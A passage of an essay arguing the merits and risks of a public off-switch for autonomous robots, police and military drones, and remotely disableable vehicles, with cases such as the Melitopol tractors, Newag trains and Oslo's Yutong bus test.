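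Suarez wants a worldwide ban on killer robots, a signed identity built into every civilian robot, and an app that shows people which drones are around them. Neither Suarez nor anyone in the thread proposes an off-switch. A protester could use the app to find out whose drone was overhead but not to stop it, as she could with an off-switch.

The switch would also give the veto to people with more reason to use it. A soldier who refuses to shoot risks prison to protect strangers, whereas people facing the guns would be protecting themselves. The thread also considers letting citizens print their own armed robots to balance the government's, and one participant replies that everybody would probably die. Giving everyone an off-switch would not carry that risk, because the switch isn't a weapon. A ruler might never send his machines if he expected the crowd to stop them.

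### How much was the soldiers' veto worth?

Several people in the thread doubted that human soldiers offer much protection. One pointed out that soldiers also commit atrocities nobody ordered, such as torture and rape, which a drone would not commit on its own. A drone's orders can also be recorded, so he preferred to campaign for accountable drone warfare. Another replied that soldiers do such things to people they see as the enemy, and that it is harder to make them see their own countrymen that way.

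Soldiers don't always refuse orders, even when they could. Another participant cited Police Battalion 101, a German unit in the Second World War, most of whose members shot civilians when ordered to. Soldiers' ability to refuse, which robots would remove, was therefore never a reliable check. But a log of orders is a poor replacement, because a tyrant who controls the courts has little to fear from it.

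A different reply was that robots need people too. People have to fuel a drone, load it and point it in the right direction, and any of them can refuse. According to figures quoted in the thread, an F-16 fighter needs 100 support staff, a Predator drone 168 and a larger Reaper drone 180. But a drone stays in the air much longer. If a Predator flies for 12 hours and an F-16 for three and a half, the Predator needs about 14 people per flying hour and the F-16 about 29.

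The ruler would still need technicians, but fewer of them for the same force, and most would work far from the people being shot at. They would be less likely to refuse, though they still could. The veto argument is weaker today than Suarez made it sound, and will get stronger as machines become able to refuel and repair each other.

### If police and army machines are exempt

A government that required off-switches would probably exempt its own forces. The EU Machinery Regulation already excludes machines built specially for such forces. The public would then have no veto over the armed machines the switch was meant to stop.

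An exemption could even leave people with less power than they have now. Police officers would carry switches like everyone else, so they could bring down a protester's drone, but the protester couldn't bring down theirs. In *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch*, Schneier (2008) warned of the same imbalance in a Microsoft patent application for devices that would obey broadcast orders, such as phones that fall silent in a concert hall. He asked whether the police would get "superuser" devices that nobody could limit and others that could limit anything, and what would happen when those devices fell into the wrong hands, which he thought was inevitable.

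Exemptions also tend to grow. The EFF, an American digital rights group, describes how devices that imitate phone masts were first used on foreign battlefields and later helped police catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. An exemption for tanks could similarly spread to police patrol robots and then to private guards' robots in shopping centres.

### If they have to obey

Without an exemption, criminals could stop police machines. In Dallas in 2016, a gunman killed five officers and shot seven others before police killed him with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. If the robot had had the receiver and he had carried a switch, he could have stopped it before it reached him. The EFF wants to ban armed police robots even in cases like this one, because it expects police to start using them at protests.

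The military problem is worse, because enemy soldiers could buy switches in a shop and use them to halt an army's vehicles. One participant in the thread objected to a ban on killer robots because only rogue nations would then have large drone armies. Someone replied that a major power could still win without fully autonomous drones, thanks to its other advantages. That is a fair defence of a ban but not of an off-switch, because the enemy could also use the switch against many of the machines that provide those advantages.

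Armies also have a reason unrelated to tyranny to reject the switch. Suarez expects combat drones to ignore outside radio signals so that an enemy can't jam or mislead them. The switch would require a receiver that accepts signals from strangers, which the drones' designers want to avoid.

Even a working receiver might not give people much of a veto. Suarez mentions an automatic sniper station on the border between the two Koreas that can hit a person over a kilometre away, though a human still decides whether to fire. The handheld switch from Darmstadt worked at a little over 70 metres. Reaching a kilometre would take about 200 times the transmitting power, and the people being shot at would have to know where the gun was. The veto works best against machines that move among people, such as a robot clearing a square.

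The switch may give people only a brief veto over police and military robots. A soldier who refuses an order can go on refusing, but an officer can restart a halted robot unless the rules for resetting it prevent this. To keep police robots stopped, people in a crowd would have to keep pressing their switches, or someone outside the police would have to control the reset.

### Positions in between

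One compromise is to make police machines shut down only when several people press their switches at once. A basic form of this idea appears in the thread's scheme for weapons that work only in large numbers, under which "everybody becomes the police".

Suppose a police robot halts when 20 different people within 50 metres press their switches within ten seconds. In a crowd of 2,000 where 2% of people press, about 40 do so, and the robot almost certainly stops. In a crowd of 200, 2% is only four people, so the robot carries on. The rule prevents five bank robbers from stopping the robot, but it also leaves someone alone with a police robot at night without protection. Twenty men who want to beat up a prisoner can still halt the robot guarding him.

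The police robot also has to count people rather than signals, or one person with 20 transmitters could pass for a crowd. That requires personal credentials. The state would probably issue them, so it could learn who had used a switch against its police. Cryptographic methods can count different people without identifying them, but protesters would have to trust that the robot used one. Many wouldn't, so fewer of them would press their switches.

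For an armed machine, a stop could also mean locking its weapon and slowing to a crawl while still being able to film and retreat. A crowd facing it would be much safer, and a robber would gain less than from a full halt. A machine that anyone could disarm would be useless on a battlefield, so army machines would need different rules abroad and at home, but a ruler planning a coup could switch the machines at home to the foreign rules.

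Receivers that run on their own circuits would be harder to remove. If opening up each machine takes an hour, 50 technicians working eight hours a day need 25 days to convert 10,000 machines. That gives someone time to refuse or tell a journalist. The benefit is modest, but it depends on people's willingness to speak up rather than on whether anyone in a crowd dares to press the switch.

Parliament or a court could hold a separate switch for the army's machines, much like Zittrain's Security Council trigger, but it would be too slow for people already under fire. Banning armed police robots, as the EFF proposes, would avoid much of the dilemma at home, though it would do nothing about the army. The police could then accept a public switch on their unarmed robots without losing much, since an officer could usually take over from a halted one.

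I doubt any state would accept a public switch on its weapons.

### Pressing for gain

People could also use the switch to rob or control each other. The examples here are hypothetical.

A thief could gain more by freezing a guard robot than a delivery robot, perhaps the contents of a warehouse rather than a parcel. Schneier asked whether a burglar could use a "no photography" order to turn off security cameras. An off-switch need not stop a guard robot from filming and raising the alarm. The halted robot would then be about as useful as a fixed camera, which is less than the owner paid for but enough to deter many thieves.

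An attacker could also use the switch to strand a passenger in a driverless car on an empty road. A driverless car should already stop for a person standing in front of it, so the switch would give the attacker little new power at close range, but it would let them choose where the car stops while staying hidden. The car should keep its doors locked from the outside and let the passenger open them from within.

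It is harder to decide whether she should be able to cancel the stop. Cancelling it would let her escape an attacker, but a passenger who has sent the car at a crowd could cancel it too. A remote operator could look through the cameras and decide, but that takes time and leaves the final decision to the company. A simpler rule would let her drive away slowly as long as the car detected nobody in its path.

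Halting a self-driving wheelchair is more like grabbing its user than stopping a machine, so the user should be able to restart it at once unless the wheelchair has hit someone. A wheelchair that its user steers isn't an autonomous machine and needs no receiver. A care robot can keep watching its patient after a stop, and its alarm should keep working too, because a relative who wants an old man to sign over his house might halt the robot to keep it from calling for help.

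Anyone being filmed by a journalist's drone could easily force it to land. A company guard could do this over an illegal waste dump and claim he thought the drone was dangerous, an excuse he would have under the same "reasonable cause" test that protects honest mistakes. Schneier raised a similar concern about the police when he asked whether officers could block cameras to avoid "another Rodney King incident". A bystander had filmed Los Angeles police beating King in 1991. If the drone sends its pictures to the newsroom as it lands, the guard can't destroy what it has already recorded, but he can still prevent further filming.

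Groups could do more harm than individuals. Suppose a shop owned by an unpopular minority has three delivery robots that each work ten hours a day, and each press of the switch delays a robot by ten minutes. Nine people could keep all three robots idle by pressing 20 times each a day, for a total of 180 stops. People who could otherwise only boycott the shop could then block its deliveries to everyone, though no single press would look like much of an offence. A court would have to look at the pattern, which it could do only if the robots recorded who pressed.

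### What makers and states have already done

The best-known case of remote disabling comes from the war in Ukraine. In 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, according to a CNN report carried by CTV News. They moved some more than 700 miles to Chechnya but couldn't start them because someone had locked them remotely. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, credits the lockout to the dealership, Agrotek, rather than the manufacturer.

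The account rests on one unnamed contact in Melitopol, who also said that the thieves seemed to have found consultants to bypass the lock. If the account is accurate, the lock did what its owner wanted. But anyone with access to the lock could also use it against a farmer who had bought his tractor honestly.

Other people have used such access against customers. *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*, a short blog post, describes a disgruntled former employee who used a remote system to disable many cars. Money.bg's *Yutong, които продават автобуси и в България, могат да блокират дистанционно возилата* recounts that in Poland, trains built by Newag stopped working after visits to a competitor's workshops. Polish hackers found that the trains had undocumented remote access and could simulate faults after standing in certain places. Newag denies sabotaging them.

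The concern about Chinese-made buses is different, because nobody has shown that anyone stopped one. In 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo area, isolated a new Yutong bus and an older Dutch one inside a mountain and tested what outsiders could do to them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* concludes that someone could "in theory" exploit Yutong's access for updates and diagnostics to affect the bus. EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* explains that the connection reached the battery and power controls through a Romanian SIM card, so the maker could in theory stop the bus.

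Yutong denied that anyone could control the buses remotely from China and said software couldn't manipulate the steering, braking or acceleration, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). The second claim doesn't contradict Ruter's main finding, since a bus without power stops anyway. Thubron, in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*, notes that Ruter reported no evidence of Yutong trying to control a bus. A source close to a British inquiry, quoted by Money.bg, said there wasn't enough evidence that this had ever happened.

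The risk also extends beyond Chinese vehicles. Denmark's largest public transport company, Movia, told NBC News that any electric bus or car whose software is online can in principle be deactivated remotely. A later Danish review found no documented security gap particular to Chinese buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026). General Motors openly offers the capability through its OnStar service, which can keep a stolen car from restarting or slow it to idling speed while the brakes and steering still work, according to OKDiario's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*.

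Researchers have also shown how a carmaker's remote access could be abused. For an Australian television programme, Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) simulated BYD's remote access to a BYD truck the researchers owned. They assumed this access from the start, so the work doesn't show that an outsider could gain that access or that BYD has ever misused it.

In the cases where people disabled machines, they did so to foil a theft, to get revenge or, if the hackers are right, to win repair work. None of these cases involved a government halting machines to control its own people. European police technologists proposed a device for stopping cars remotely, in documents that came to light in 2014, but an EU source said in 2017 that nobody was developing it. The American government's June 2026 order to Anthropic shows that a state can make a company cut off its users, although that order concerned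 software.

Public bodies don't like other people being able to switch off their machines. Fortune (2025) reports that Ruter responded to its test by announcing stricter security requirements and is developing firewalls to keep control local. If a bus operator won't let its supplier have even a theoretical off-switch, an army is unlikely to accept a real one that everyone carries.

### Power for whoever runs the system

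If switches need personal credentials, the authority that issues them could take them away from people it dislikes. If the certificates last a week, it could do this without announcing a revocation, by no longer renewing them for one ethnic group or one city. Within a week, none of those people's switches would work, and they might not find out until they needed to stop a machine.

The authority could also exempt machines in secret. Public testing would catch some of these exemptions. If 1% of the machines on the streets ignore the signal and inspectors test 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 0.1% ignore it, the chance falls to about 26%. A machine that ignores only certain people's switches would pass unless the inspectors used those people's switches. The police may also keep their own machines out of the test.

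An authority that can halt all machines at once can break a strike or shut down a city that votes against it. Requiring several independent bodies to approve a halt would help only while they stayed independent. It is safer not to build the function at all, though manufacturers could still stop their own machines with a bad software update.

An open close-range stop avoids most of these dangers because it has no credential to revoke and no central command to misuse. But whoever writes the receiver's software can make it ignore people's signals, so outside experts would need to be able to inspect that software and check that machines run it.

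### One office or millions of hands

In CNN's *Killing the immortal* (2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin calls kill switches a "no-brainer" but says it is unclear who will control them. The article names governments and owners as candidates but doesn't mention the public. Giving the public control would prevent abuse by a single office, but it would also let any thief use the switch. Most thieves couldn't use it if one office held control, though a corrupt minister or a single successful hacker could then reach every machine.

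A single central switch and millions of personal ones can cause the same average number of wrongful stops but spread them very differently over time. Suppose a country has a million machines. If one office can halt them all, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone abuses this power, the average is 10,000 wrongful stops a year. The average is the same if a million people carry switches and one in a hundred wrongly stops one machine each year. With personal switches, that is about 27 wrongful stops a day, which police and repair services can deal with. With central control, the country may have none for decades and then lose every machine at once, including those carrying patients.

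The office can also benefit from its power without halting anything. A mayor who knows that the government can stop every bus in her city may give in to its demands, whereas a person with a pocket switch can threaten to stop only the bus in front of him.
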